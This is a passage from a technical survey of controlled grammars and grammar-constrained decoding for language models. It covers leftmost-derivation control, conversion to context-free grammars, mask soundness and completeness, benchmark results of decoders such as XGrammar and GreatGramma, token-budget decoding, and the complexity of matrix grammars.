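After p1 the control language requires p2, which rewrites B, but the derivation has to rewrite A because A is the leftmost nonterminal. The same happens after p3. A derivation can therefore finish only if it replaces A with a terminal right away. p5 turns AB into aB, which leaves B as the leftmost nonterminal, and p6 then gives aa. The productions p7 and p8 give bb in the same way. These are the only two of the infinitely many strings ww that can still be derived.

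Letting each step rewrite either of the first two nonterminals, instead of only the first, can restore the whole language. Zemek studies the general case, n-limited derivations, in which every step must rewrite one of the first n nonterminals. The copy grammar never has more than two nonterminals in its string, so n = 2 is enough. Zemek proves that each increase in n makes programmed grammars more powerful, using a hierarchy that T. Kasai found for a related kind of grammar in 1970. They can generate strings of six equal blocks with n = 2 but not with n = 1. Zemek proposes n-limited derivations as a compromise that would let parsers keep some of the determinism of leftmost order.

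Letting a step rewrite any of the first l nonterminals adds power only if terminals may stand between them. Meduna, Čermák and Masopust (2010), in *Some Power-Decreasing Derivation Restrictions in Grammar Systems*, also allow this choice, but only within the first unbroken block of nonterminals. They proved that regular control then yields exactly the context-free languages for every l, even if productions may replace whole strings of nonterminals. In the proof, a machine with a stack simulates the grammar. It keeps up to l leading nonterminals and the state of the control in its finite memory, and the rest of the string on the stack.

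In the copy grammar, this allows one more letter per copy. The string aAB has an unbroken block, so p2 can rewrite it as aAaB. Now an a separates the nonterminals, and B cannot be rewritten until A is gone. The grammar generates exactly the six strings ww in which w has one or two letters.

Terminals have this effect in much more general grammars. Baker (1972), in *Arbitrary Grammars Generating Context-Free Languages*, reports theorems by G. Matthews from the 1960s showing that the left-to-right derivations of any grammar, even an unrestricted one, produce a context-free language. Baker traced this and several similar results to one mechanism. Terminals never change once written, so they store little information that later steps could use. The symbols on either side of a long enough run of terminals therefore have to develop independently, as in a context-free derivation.

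### Turning the control into an ordinary grammar

A grammar with regular control of strict leftmost derivations can be converted directly into an equivalent context-free grammar. The conversion uses a finite-state machine that reads the control word one production name at a time. The new grammar has a nonterminal [q, X, q′] for every nonterminal X of the old one and every pair of states q and q′. This symbol generates the strings that X can produce while the machine moves from q, its state just before the derivation rewrites X, to q′, its state once no nonterminals derived from X remain.

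Take a production p: A → BC, and suppose that reading the name p moves the machine from q to r. The new grammar then contains, for all states s and t,

[q, A, t] → [r, B, s] [s, C, t]

The state s is a guess about where the machine will be when B is finished. The productions for [r, B, s] make sure that the guess is right, because they generate only strings whose derivation ends in s. In general, a production p: A → x₀B₁x₁…Bₖxₖ, where the x's are strings of terminals, becomes

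[q, A, sₖ] → x₀ [r, B₁, s₁] x₁ [s₁, B₂, s₂] x₂ … [sₖ₋₁, Bₖ, sₖ] xₖ

for every choice of the states s₁ to sₖ. If the right-hand side has no nonterminals, the new production is simply [q, A, r] → x₀. A new start symbol leads to [q₀, S, f] for the machine's initial state q₀ and each accepting state f.

The construction relies on strict leftmost order, in which the derivation finishes B before it starts on C. The steps for B therefore form one unbroken stretch of the control word, as do the steps for C. In the copy grammar, the steps for A and B alternate (p1 p2 p3 p4 and so on), so no single state s marks the point where A's part ends and B's begins.

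Appearance checking needs only one more kind of production. If the derivation may skip p when X is the leftmost nonterminal, and reading the name p moves the machine from q to r, the grammar includes [q, X, t] → [r, X, t] for every t. Skips made when no nonterminals remain affect only which states count as accepting.

A grammar with m nonterminals and a machine with k states give at most mk² new nonterminals, besides the start symbol. A production with j nonterminals on its right-hand side becomes at most kʲ⁺¹ productions, provided the machine has only one possible move for each state and name. For a production with two nonterminals and a machine with ten states, that is up to 1,000 copies. Long productions could yield many more, but helper nonterminals can split them into steps with at most two nonterminals each, and the helper steps leave the state unchanged. The growth is then at most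 cubic in the number of states. Many of the new nonterminals are usually useless, because no derivation reaches them or none can finish from them, and a standard clean-up deletes them.

Szilard languages, which Cojocaru and Mäkinen study, suggest a shorter proof. A grammar's Szilard language contains, for each finished derivation, the list of production names in the order they were applied. If the derivations are strict leftmost, this language is always context-free, and so is its intersection with a regular control language. The text can be read off the lists in that intersection if each production writes its terminals before its nonterminals, and helper nonterminals can always put a grammar in this form. Without the leftmost order, even the Szilard language of a context-free grammar need not be context-free.

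### Login before transfer

This construction suits the bank's second rule, that a login call must come before any transfer. Suppose the assistant's session is a list of calls, with a balance query as a third tool. In the following grammar, S stands for the session, C for a call, and each tool's name for the full text of its call.

- k1: S → C S
- k2: S → C
- k3: C → login
- k4: C → transfer
- k5: C → balance

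The control machine has two states, 0 before any login and 1 after one, and both are accepting. The name k3 moves the machine to state 1, k4 is allowed only in state 1, and the other names leave the state unchanged.

This control enforces the bank's rule when derivations are strictly leftmost, because the calls then appear in the text in the same order as their productions in the control word. Without that restriction, the derivation S ⇒ CS ⇒ CC could rewrite the second C first, giving C login, and then turn the first C into a transfer. Its control word k1 k2 k3 k4 is allowed, but the transfer comes before the login in the text.

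The construction yields eight triples, two of which are useless because the machine never returns from 1 to 0. The other six have these productions:

| Nonterminal | May become |
|---|---|
| [0, C, 0] | balance |
| [0, C, 1] | login |
| [1, C, 1] | login, transfer or balance |
| [0, S, 0] | [0, C, 0] [0, S, 0], or [0, C, 0] |
| [0, S, 1] | [0, C, 0] [0, S, 1], or [0, C, 1] [1, S, 1], or [0, C, 1] |
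| [1, S, 1] | [1, C, 1] [1, S, 1], or [1, C, 1] |

The start symbol leads to [0, S, 0] for a session without a login and to [0, S, 1] for a session with one. Only [1, C, 1] can produce a transfer, and it appears only after [0, C, 1] has produced a login. If the bank added a logout call, the production for that call would move the machine back to state 0, and the two useless triples would no longer be useless.

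The rule is this easy because the machine has to store only one fact. Requiring variables to be declared before use looks similar, but context-free grammars cannot enforce it because they cannot compare names of any length. The lecture slides *Formale Sprachen* (Fernau, 2013) illustrate this with a program fragment that declares a variable x and then assigns a value to y.

### Barring a derivation is not barring a string

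Since a single allowed derivation is enough to generate a string, the control can exclude the string only by excluding every derivation of it.

Control can remove ambiguity but keep the wrong grouping, as the ambiguous grammar for subtraction shows. Its productions are m: N → N − N and n: N → 1. The string 1−1−1 has two strict leftmost derivations, m m n n n and m n m n n. If the control language forbids m directly after m, only the second derivation remains, and it groups the string as 1−(1−1) instead of (1−1)−1. Longer strings also keep exactly one derivation each, so the control removes the ambiguity without removing any strings.

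The same mistake in the bank's grammar would be more serious. Suppose a programmer later adds a separate category for payments, with k6: C → P and k7: P → transfer, and forgets to update the control. The machine still blocks k4 before a login, but applying k6 and then k7 produces an identical transfer.

In an unambiguous grammar, barring a string's only strict leftmost derivation also bars the string. A designer can often prove that a particular grammar is unambiguous, but no program can decide this for every context-free grammar. Placing the condition on the text itself is safer. For the second rule, a finite-state machine can read the calls instead of the production names, and the intersection of its regular language with the grammar's language is again context-free. This intersection excludes every string with a transfer before the first login, however the original grammar derives it.

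### Control along the paths of the tree

The limit to context-free languages applies to regular control of the order of derivation steps. The control that David Weir introduced for natural language applies instead to paths in the derivation tree. According to *Pumping Lemmas for the Control Language Hierarchy*, Weir's definition is a variation of a general formalism by Ginsburg and Spanier.

*Upper Bounds on Recognition of a Hierarchy of Non-Context-Free Languages* (Palis and Shende, 1988) describes a form of control in which each production marks one symbol on its right-hand side as distinguished. In the derivation tree, the edge from a nonterminal to its distinguished child is labelled with the name of the production. These edges form paths down to the leaves, and the names along each path must spell a word in the control set. A nonterminal that is not distinguished starts a new path. The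 condition applies to the finished tree, so the order of the derivation steps does not affect whether it is met.

A regular control set adds no generative power here either. Each nonterminal can carry the state of the control machine down its path, so the grammar stays context-free. Weir therefore starts with context-free control sets. Palis and Shende give an example for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, with the productions l1: Z → aZ, l2: Z → Zc, l3: Z → bZ and l4: Z → b. The distinguished symbol is Z in the first three productions and b in the last. The control set consists of the words (l1 l2)ⁿ l3ⁿ⁻¹ l4. For n = 2, the path l1 l2 l1 l2 l3 l4 gives aabbcc.

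Path control can also generate the copy language. Take the productions la: Z → aZ, ra: Z → Za and ea: Z → a, together with lb, rb and eb, which do the same for b. The control set requires the l-productions to come first and to spell w. The r-productions then spell w backwards, with an e-production in place of the last one. For w = aab:

| Production | Current string |
|---|---|
| start | Z |
| la | aZ |
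| la | aaZ |
| lb | aabZ |
| rb | aabZb |
| ra | aabZab |
| ea | aabaab |

The r-productions build the second copy from its end, so pairs that cross in the text are nested along the path. The control word therefore has to match w with its mirror image, which a context-free control set can do.

Both grammars have only one nonterminal in the string at any time, so all their derivations are strict leftmost. Strict leftmost derivation alone therefore does not limit a controlled grammar to context-free languages. The limit holds when the control language is regular, but a context-free control language is enough to exceed it. Grammars like these two, with at most one nonterminal on the right-hand side of each production, are called linear. *Control sets on linear grammars* builds another hierarchy by controlling them repeatedly.

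Weir's hierarchy also applies control repeatedly. Level 0 contains the context-free languages, and each further level uses control sets from the level below. Every level is closed under union, concatenation, repetition and intersection with regular languages. All the languages are semilinear, meaning that the possible numbers of each letter follow finitely many linear patterns, so the hierarchy excludes the language of all strings of a's whose length is a power of two.

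Weir left open whether a program can recognise these languages in polynomial time. A string can have exponentially many derivation trees, so checking the paths of each tree separately can take exponential time. Palis and Shende run the recogniser for the control set alongside the recogniser for the text, which lets them discard partial derivations early if their paths cannot satisfy the control set. Their method also stores many derivations in one compact record, as standard context-free parsers do. For a string of length n and a language at level k, its running time is at most proportional to n^(3·2^k), which is n³ for context-free languages, n⁶ at level 1 and n¹² at level 2.

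Polynomial time can still be slow, since n⁶ is 10¹⁸ for a text of 1,000 symbols. A recogniser also works on finished strings, but a decoder has to compute a mask for an unfinished one.

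## How a decoder keeps output inside a grammar, and what has been proved

To compute the mask, a decoder has to judge every token in the vocabulary as a possible continuation of the unfinished text.

### Viability and the mask

Let V be the model's vocabulary, and let detok(w) be the characters that a token sequence w spells. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2027), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, call w viable under a grammar G if at least one continuation turns it into a text of the grammar's language L(G):

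viable(w) if and only if detok(wu) ∈ L(G) for some token sequence u

The continuation u may be empty, so a finished text is also viable. After a viable prefix w, the exact mask contains every token v for which wv is not viable. It also contains the end-of-text token, unless detok(w) already belongs to L(G). The decoder sets the scores of the masked tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. It then divides each remaining probability by the sum of all the remaining ones, so that they add up to 1 again:

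p′(v | w) = p(v | w) / Σ p(t | w), summed over the unmasked tokens t

This division is called renormalisation. Suppose a model gives 50% to a closing bracket that the grammar rules out, 30% to a plus sign and 20% to ending the text. After masking and renormalisation, the plus sign has 60% and the ending 40%. The ratio between them stays the same at this step, although the relative probabilities of whole texts can change.

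The program that computes the mask is called a checker. It can be wrong in two ways, so correctness has two parts:

- Soundness: if viable(w) and the checker allows v after w, then viable(wv).
- Completeness: if viable(wv), then the checker allows v after w.

A checker must be sound, so that the model never writes a prefix that cannot be extended to a valid text, and complete, so that the model can generate every valid text. Either property alone is trivial to achieve, since a checker can be sound by blocking every token or complete by allowing every token. If a checker has both properties and allows the end-of-text token exactly when the text is valid, the decoder always has at least one allowed token. After a viable prefix, either the text is already valid and the model may stop, or some completion exists and the checker allows its first token.

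### From tokens to characters to terminals

In the grammars of the previous sections, most terminals were single characters. Practical parsers use larger ones, such as "number" or "string", and a regular expression defines the character sequences that count as each. Checking a text then takes three stages:

tokens → characters → terminals → accept or reject

The first stage spells out the tokens as characters. In the second, a finite-state program called a lexer groups the characters into terminals. In the third, a pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine with a stack, reads the terminals and checks their arrangement. The stack lets it match nested brackets.

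Lexers usually take the longest match, so they read ++ as one increment operator instead of two plus signs. The lexer therefore completes a terminal only when the next character cannot extend it. This simple rule is occasionally wrong. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) gives the example of List<List<T>> in Java, which ends with two closing brackets that a longest-match lexer reads as the operator >>.

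Token boundaries do not match terminal boundaries, because a tokenizer splits text by how often character sequences occur in its training data, without using the grammar. A token can span several terminals, such as three opening brackets, or contain only part of one, such as "tru" from the JSON value "true". An ordinary parser cannot accept or reject "tru" because it works only on whole terminals. The checker therefore has to work out which terminals a token completes and which ones it could still become part of.

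### Why ")" is blocked after "1" but not after "(1"

Bhat and colleagues illustrate the process with sums such as 1+2 and (1+2)+3. The start symbol is E (expression), A stands for a single value, and the terminal N matches any run of digits.

- E → A
- E → A + E
- A → N
- A → ( E )

Spaces may appear between terminals, and the parser ignores them. The vocabulary includes the tokens 1, 2, 12, +, (, ), 1+ and )+.

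Suppose the model has written 1. Another digit could follow, so the lexer has not yet passed an N to the parser, and the parser's stack is empty. If the model has written (1 instead, the lexer is in the same state, but the parser's stack holds the opening bracket.

| Next token | Terminals the parser has to read | After 1 | After (1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 12 | N | allowed | allowed |
| + or 1+ | N + | allowed | allowed |
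| ) | N ) | blocked | allowed |
| )+ | N ) + | blocked | allowed |
| ( | N ( | blocked | blocked |
| end of text | N, then the end | allowed | blocked |

A closing bracket ends the number, so the parser has to read `N` and then `)`. After `1`, the closing bracket fails because the stack holds no opening bracket to match it, and no later output can supply one. After `(1`, it matches the opening bracket and completes the text `(1)`. An opening bracket fails in both cases because it would start a second value without a plus sign after the first.

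### What the decoder computes in advance

Running the lexer and parser separately on every token is too slow. Park and colleagues timed Outlines, a decoder that checks each token during generation, on simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python. It needed about 3 seconds per token with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and about 15 seconds with one of 152,000. Their own algorithm, GreatGramma, does most of the work before generation starts:

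1. For every lexer state and every token, it lists the terminals that the token completes, followed by one terminal that the lexer could produce next. Bhat and colleagues call such a short sequence a head. The middle column of the table above lists heads.
2. It inverts this list, so that a lexer state and a head give the set of matching tokens. Many tokens share a head: 1, 2 and 12 all have the head N when the lexer is inside a number.
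3. For every combination of lexer and parser states, it sorts the heads into three groups. If the parser can read a head with an empty stack, it can read it with any stack, because a pushdown automaton only ever works on the top. The tokens for such a head are always allowed. If even a copy of the parser without a stack rejects the head, its tokens are always blocked. The remaining heads depend on the stack.

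During generation, the decoder tracks the lexer state and the parser's stack. At each step, it starts with the tokens that are always allowed, tests the stack-dependent heads against the current stack, and adds the tokens for each head that passes. In the example, N + is always allowed, N N is always blocked, and whether N ) is allowed depends on the stack.

The algorithm checks only one terminal beyond the current token, although infinitely many continuations are possible, so it can allow a prefix that no valid text completes. For example, a grammar might have S → N N as its only production, where N is a number, and forbid spaces. After the digit 1, the parser can read N and still needs a second N, but more digits can't provide it because the lexer reads 12 as one number. The checker would still allow the 1. If the grammar permits spaces that the parser ignores, the text can be completed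 as "1 2". The algorithm is therefore exact only when such a separator exists.

### The machine-checked proof

Bhat and colleagues, who include two of GreatGramma's three authors, wrote its checker in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. A conference accepted the paper in November 2026. The main theorem states that, for every viable prefix w and every token v, the checker allows v exactly when detok(wvu) ∈ L(G) for some u. It allows the end-of-text token exactly when detok(w) ∈ L(G). The checker is therefore both sound and complete, provided that four assumptions hold:

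- Every character is a token by itself, and no token is empty. Any continuation in characters can then also be written in tokens.
- No terminal matches the empty string.
- The lexer and the parser have no dead ends. From any situation that either of them can reach, some further input leads to acceptance, so a run that has not failed can still succeed.
- A universal separator exists. This is a whitespace character that belongs to no other terminal, ends any terminal before it, and has no effect on the parser.

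Soundness was the harder half to prove, and the proof depends on the last two assumptions. Suppose the checker allows a token because the parser can read one of its heads. Since the parser has no dead ends, some sequence of terminals leads from there to acceptance. The lexer can produce that sequence if a separator between adjacent terminals keeps them from merging, as two numbers otherwise would. The characters of this sequence, including the separators, complete the text, and the model could write them because every character is a token.

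The separator assumption excludes some important formats, such as Python and YAML, where line breaks and indentation mark structure and a parser cannot ignore them. In JSON, a space cannot be the separator because it can occur inside a quoted string. Bhat and colleagues use a line break in their JSON example, which cannot occur unescaped inside a string.

The assumption about characters can also fail in practice, because some tokenizers split one Unicode character across several tokens. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* that GreatGramma's lexer misreads such text and so rejects valid input.

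The attempt to prove the lexer correct exposed a bug in the published algorithm. The regular expression (ab)\*a matches strings such as a, aba and ababa. A machine for it has two states: reading a leads from the start state to the accepting state, and reading b leads back. The published lexer let the text end in the start state so that it could accept empty text. But the machine is also in the start state after reading "ab", so the lexer let the text end in the middle of an unfinished terminal. The corrected version has a separate start state that the machine never returns to. The original paper had described its method as simple enough to test heavily, but those tests did not reveal the bug.

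Bhat and colleagues showed that the assumptions can be met by proving all of them for one example, a shallow JSON language with strings, numbers, truth values, arrays and objects. The example's vocabulary mixes single characters with longer tokens such as "true", but it is not the vocabulary of a deployed model.

The theorem covers only part of a working system. The proof takes a lexer and a parser as given and does not cover the step that builds them from a written grammar, so it would not catch a mistake there. Each new grammar needs its own proof that the theorem's assumptions hold. The verified code includes a search that can take exponential time, because it was written for clarity, and the fast Python version of GreatGramma is a separate, unverified program. The software that applies the mask to the model's scores is also unverified.

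According to Bhat and colleagues, this is the first machine-checked proof of an entire grammar-constrained decoding algorithm. *AGDecode* (2026) adds rules about meaning to a grammar. Its core theorems are also machine-checked, in the proof assistant Rocq, but the proof leaves some decisions to an external solver.

### Faults in working decoders

Park and colleagues tested three other decoders in 2025 by feeding them valid programs token by token. XGrammar could not process the Java grammar, and on the Python and Go grammars it crashed or ran forever. SynCode blocked valid tokens on the Go grammar with all three tokenizers, possibly because it considers only a fixed number of future terminals. Outlines was too slow. Park and colleagues call these faults "soundness bugs", but blocking a valid token is a failure of completeness in the sense used here.

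XGrammar has since replaced its parser. GCVE's security advisory *GHSA-5CMR-4PX5-23PC* (August 2025) warned that a user could send XGrammar into infinite recursion by supplying a certain kind of grammar. Miggo's *CVE-2025-57809* traces the fault to left-recursive rules such as N → N − 1, which the old parser could expand without end. Version 0.1.21 introduced an Earley parser, which can handle every context-free grammar. It is unclear whether the same fault caused the endless loops in the 2025 tests, because Park and colleagues knew that XGrammar did not accept left recursion and had translated their grammars by hand.

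NVD's *CVE-2025-58446* describes a later fault, fixed in version 0.1.24. An optimiser introduced in version 0.1.23 was so slow on grammars of more than 100,000 characters that an attacker could use it to tie up a model provider's servers. OSV's *CVE-2026-25048* reports another fault, a crash on deeply nested grammars, fixed in version 0.1.32.

In August 2026 Li and colleagues published a larger comparison that included their own decoder, PSC. They used 1,000 programs in each of three languages and 1,000 JSON schemas. The table gives the share of samples that each decoder handled correctly with the Llama 3 tokenizer.

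| Decoder | Java | Go | SQL | JSON schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| GreatGramma | 100.0% | 99.9% | 97.1% | 99.6% |
| LLGuidance | 100.0% | error | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Formatron | 99.4% | stopped responding | 67.0% | stopped responding |
| PSC | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

XGrammar now works on Java and Go, two of the three languages it had failed on. The comparison did not cover Python. SynCode is not in the table because it still blocked the correct next token too often. All of PSC's errors came from the lexer it shares with GreatGramma.

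These pass rates mostly measure completeness. All the programs were valid, so a decoder passed if it never blocked the next token, and a decoder that blocked nothing would have scored 100%. Only the JSON test also included invalid samples (2,072 of them).

Soundness is more doubtful for some of these tools. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, report that GreatGramma and SynCode sometimes fail to mask invalid tokens. The end-of-text bug and grammars without a separator can both cause this in GreatGramma. SynCode's lookahead is approximate by design, and Li and colleagues say that it accepts some invalid tokens to avoid parser runs during generation. Sullivan and Koller also found that LLGuidance rejected valid C++ programs, and they suspect a lexer problem.

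### A viable prefix is not a finished text

An exact mask guarantees that the text is valid if the model ends it, but not that the model will end it. In the grammar for sums, a text such as 1+1+1+ stays viable for as long as the model keeps adding terms, and in a series of opening brackets, each new bracket moves the text further from a valid ending.

Even with an exact mask, a model can have a substantial chance of never finishing. Take the language of balanced brackets followed by an x, such as x and (())x. Suppose a model opens a new bracket with probability p at every step. Otherwise it closes one or, if none are open, writes the x and finishes. When p is greater than one half, the probability of ever finishing is (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.6 that is two thirds, so on average one run in three continues forever. A real model's probabilities change with the text, but the mask does not favour tokens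 that lead to an ending.

In practice every decoder has a token limit, which cuts off both texts that would never end and texts that would have ended a little later. Sullivan and Koller used a limit of 500 tokens and a rare programming language, Bython, which is Python with braces instead of indentation. When XGrammar-2, the successor to XGrammar, enforced a grammar, the share of syntactically correct programs rose from 6.7% to 52.1% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 13.0% to 72.0% for a 20-billion-parameter GPT model. Sullivan and Koller attribute the remaining failures to the token limit.

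### Decoding within a token budget

A decoder can avoid truncation if it knows how far the text is from a valid ending. Let need(w) be the smallest number of further tokens that would complete w. With r tokens left, the decoder allows v only if

1 + need(wv) ≤ r

Suppose the model has written `((1` in the grammar for sums, and three tokens remain. A closing bracket is allowed, because one more bracket then completes the text. Another digit is also allowed, because it leaves two tokens for the two brackets. A plus sign is not allowed, because a number and both brackets would have to follow it, and only two tokens would remain.

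*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) proves that a budget mask of this kind is exact. If a valid text fits into the budget at the start, every output is valid, whatever the model or sampling method. Any mask that allows more tokens would let some model produce an invalid text. If no valid text fits, the decoder can report this before it starts. In the paper's tests on JSON schemas, the mask had no effect until the last 17 to 38 tokens of the budget.

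Computing need(w) is difficult when the grammar allows unlimited nesting, because the parser's stack can then take infinitely many forms. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) estimates it for LL(1) grammars, a restricted class that a parser can process by looking one terminal ahead. Another option is to reserve a fixed number of tokens for the ending. How well this works depends on the format. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) compares two notations for sentence meaning. In one, closing a truncated text never took more than eight tokens, mostly brackets, so a small reserve was enough. In the other it took up to 40, and reserving that many leaves less room for content even when the text could be closed with fewer.

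Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, cover context-free grammars in general with a decoder called SWYB. Before generation, it computes the distance to a valid ending for every parser state and every stack up to a height H. For each terminal, it counts the fewest tokens that can spell it. During generation, SWYB does the following at each step:

1. It collects the tokens the model rates most likely and adds tokens that the parser could use next, even if the model considers them improbable.
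2. It discards every token after which the distance to an ending exceeds the remaining budget.
3. It raises the scores of some of the remaining tokens towards the best score among them. The increase grows as the distance approaches the budget.
4. It keeps the few best partial texts and extends them in parallel, a method known as beam search.

In a simple example, the grammar allows balanced brackets followed by an x, and SWYB has a budget of three tokens and builds two texts in parallel. In the first step, both "(" and "x" are possible, since "(" can still become "()x". In the second, SWYB keeps "()" but discards "((", which would need three more tokens when only one would remain. The third step adds the x. SWYB returns "()x" because the model gives it a higher score than "x" alone.

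Collura and colleagues prove that every text SWYB returns is valid, and that SWYB returns one whenever the distance computed at the start is within the budget. Otherwise, SWYB reports that it cannot guarantee a valid text. One may still exist, because the shortest valid ending could require a stack higher than H.

Collura and colleagues tested SWYB on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and a limit of 120 tokens. The tasks were to answer 100 requests for JSON, translate 1,034 database questions into SQL, and translate 6,185 drone instructions into temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time. All of SWYB's outputs were syntactically valid. On JSON, five other constrained decoders produced valid output in 88% to 96% of cases and matched the schema in 77% to 90%, compared with 100% for SWYB.

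The JSON comparison measures more than the effect of distance guidance. When Collura and colleagues raised the limit to 4,096 tokens for four of the other decoders, 95% to 100% of the outputs were valid JSON, but only 79% to 93% matched the schema. They conclude that those decoders keep opening new structures because nothing guides them towards an ending. That can explain unfinished outputs, but not outputs that are valid JSON and break the schema, because those are finished. For those, either the grammar was looser than the schema or the checker was faulty, and distance guidance would not fix either problem.

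Accuracy on the other tasks improved slightly. Between 51.5% and 62.8% of SQL queries returned the right result, depending on the model, which was 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points above the best alternative. Much of this accuracy came from beam search. When SWYB kept one candidate text instead of four and did not adjust scores, its accuracy on SQL fell to between 22% and 26%, well below the same models' accuracy without any constraint, although every query was still syntactically valid. In that setting, SWYB often had to use tokens that the parser proposed but to which the model assigned low probability.

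A guaranteed ending can also be dangerous. Suppose the bank assistant reaches its token limit while writing "200" euros one digit at a time. An ordinary decoder leaves an incomplete transfer request, which the bank's program rejects. A budget-aware decoder may close the request after "20", and the program then transfers 20 euros instead of 200.

### Speed

Computing a mask has become much faster since 2025, when GreatGramma took 5 to 32 milliseconds per token on programming languages. PSC takes about 2.5 microseconds. LLGuidance, the next fastest decoder in Li and colleagues' comparison, took about 72 microseconds on JSON schemas and 0.8 to 1.8 milliseconds on programming languages. Li and colleagues proved that, for deterministic grammars, the combinations of lexer state and parser stack that permit a given token form a regular language, so a finite-state machine can read the stack once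 and look up a complete precomputed mask.

PSC's speed requires long preparation. Each JSON schema takes about half a minute to a minute, and the SQL grammar took up to 80 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory. SWYB needs only 0.3 seconds to prepare a JSON schema, but 3 hours and 40 minutes for SQL with up to three nested queries. SWYB also slows generation, taking 6 to 13 seconds per SQL query compared with less than a second for the unconstrained models.

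For tool calls, where the set of tools can change with every request, *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reuses prepared masks for the parts that different grammars share and reports almost no slowdown. Complex grammars still slow the same decoder. Sullivan and Koller found that generation took about twice as long as without constraints for C++ and seven to nine times as long for Bython. They group tokens that are interchangeable under the grammar, such as different words inside a variable name, and test only one from each group. For C++, this reduces 128,256 tokens to about 3,100 groups. For Bython, constrained generation then takes 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as unconstrained generation when the model handles one request at a time.

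## Whether a decoder can enforce a controlled grammar

The decoders in the previous section work from context-free grammars. Most constrained decoding methods take these grammars in EBNF, a standard notation for productions, as Li and colleagues note in their XGrammar-2 paper. A controlled grammar can express more, such as a requirement that two fields match. Whether a decoder can enforce one depends on the kind of control. Some kinds add little work, but others can make the mask too slow to compute in practice, and no general method exists for grammars with appearance checking.

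### The mask depends only on the language

A controlled grammar restricts derivations, but a language model emits only tokens. After each prefix, the decoder's mask allows the tokens that can still lead to a text in the language. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that any two context-free grammars for the same language give the same mask after every prefix. The argument carries over to controlled grammars because the mask depends only on which texts are valid. Control that only removes one of the two ways to group 1−1−1 therefore doesn't change what the model may write.

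The choice of grammar affects how much work the decoder does. Alpay and Senturk compare two grammars for the set of all strings of a's and b's, where the correct mask never blocks a letter. With the productions S → aS, S → bS and S → λ, the decoder needs to remember only one state. With S → SS, S → a and S → b, a string can be divided in many ways, and a decoder that tracks them all records about 167 million splits for a string of 1,000 letters. Control that removes ambiguity could save time, even though it leaves the mask unchanged.

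### Viability as an emptiness test

Let Σ be the alphabet and wΣ* the set of all strings that begin with w. If every character is also a token, the prefix w is viable exactly when L ∩ wΣ* is nonempty. To compute an exact mask, a decoder must run this test on wv for every token v. *ChopChop* (2025) applies the same idea to rules about the meaning of programs, allowing a token if the resulting text can be completed into a program that meets the specification.

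The language wΣ* is regular because a finite-state machine can check w one character at a time and then accept anything. All the families of controlled grammars in the earlier table of closure results are closed under intersection with regular languages, so a decoder can compute exact masks for any of these families with decidable emptiness.

The converse also holds. Suppose a program could compute exact masks for every grammar in a family. To find out whether a grammar with start symbol S generates any string, we add a new start symbol S′ and the productions S′ → aS and S′ → b. The control allows either S′ → b alone or S′ → aS followed by a permitted derivation in the old grammar. If L is the old language, the new one is aL ∪ {b}. The empty prefix is viable because b is a valid text, so the exact mask for the first token allows a if and only if L is nonempty.

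| Grammar | Exact mask | Check of a finished text |
|---|---|---|
| Regular control of strict leftmost derivations | computable, as for context-free grammars | computable |
| Matrix grammars without appearance checking | computable, but sometimes extremely slow | computable |
| Appearance checking, no erasing productions | no general method | computable |
| Appearance checking and erasing productions | no general method | no general method |

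The state-triple construction turns a grammar with regular control of strict leftmost derivations into an ordinary context-free grammar before generation starts. The only drawback is that the new grammar is larger. Any decoder for context-free grammars can use it, including the one that Bhat and colleagues proved exact, if the new grammar meets their assumptions.

Triples can also record positions in the text instead of derivation steps. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) uses them this way for diffusion language models, which fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. The texts that fit the parts already written form a regular language. The decoder intersects this language with the grammar by labelling each nonterminal with the state of a finite-state machine before and after the characters that the nonterminal generates. These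 labels do not depend on the order of the derivation steps, so they also work for matrix grammars.

### Matrix grammars and Petri nets

For matrix grammars without appearance checking, the emptiness test can be translated into a question about Petri nets. The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ, for example, has a grammar with three matrices: (S → ABC), (A → aA, B → bB, C → cC) and (A → a, B → b, C → c). In Hauschildt and Jantzen's translation, markers represent the symbols in the current string, and one more marker shows the state of a machine that tracks progress through the matrices. For this grammar, the machine is in state q0 between matrices, in q1 or q2 inside the second matrix, and in q3 or q4 inside the third.

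An emptiness test can leave out the places for terminals, because no production ever removes a terminal. The derivation of abc then looks like this:

| Production | Markers on nonterminals | State of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| start | S | q0 |
| S → ABC | A, B, C | q0 |
| A → a | B, C | q3 |
| B → b | C | q4 |
| C → c | none | q0 |

The grammar generates a string exactly when the net can reach the arrangement in the last row from the one in the first. Deciding whether a net can reach one arrangement from another is called the reachability problem.

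To test a prefix, the decoder adds text positions to the nonterminals. Suppose the model has written aab and the decoder is testing whether c can come next. In aabc, A has to cover positions 0 to 2, B positions 2 to 3, and C everything from position 3 on, since no other division fits the letters. Producing two a's takes one use of the second matrix, but that matrix also gives B a second b, which doesn't fit before the c. The net can never remove all the markers from its nonterminals, so the decoder blocks c. If the next letter is b instead, B covers two positions, and the derivation can finish with aabbcc.

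Mayr proved in 1981 that reachability is decidable, but it is extremely hard in general. Lipton had shown in 1976 that it requires at least exponential memory, and no upper bound was known until Leroux and Schmitz gave one in 2015. Their *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019) lowered that bound to the growth rate of the Ackermann function. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (Czerwiński and Orlikowski, 2021) proves a matching lower bound, which Leroux also proved independently.

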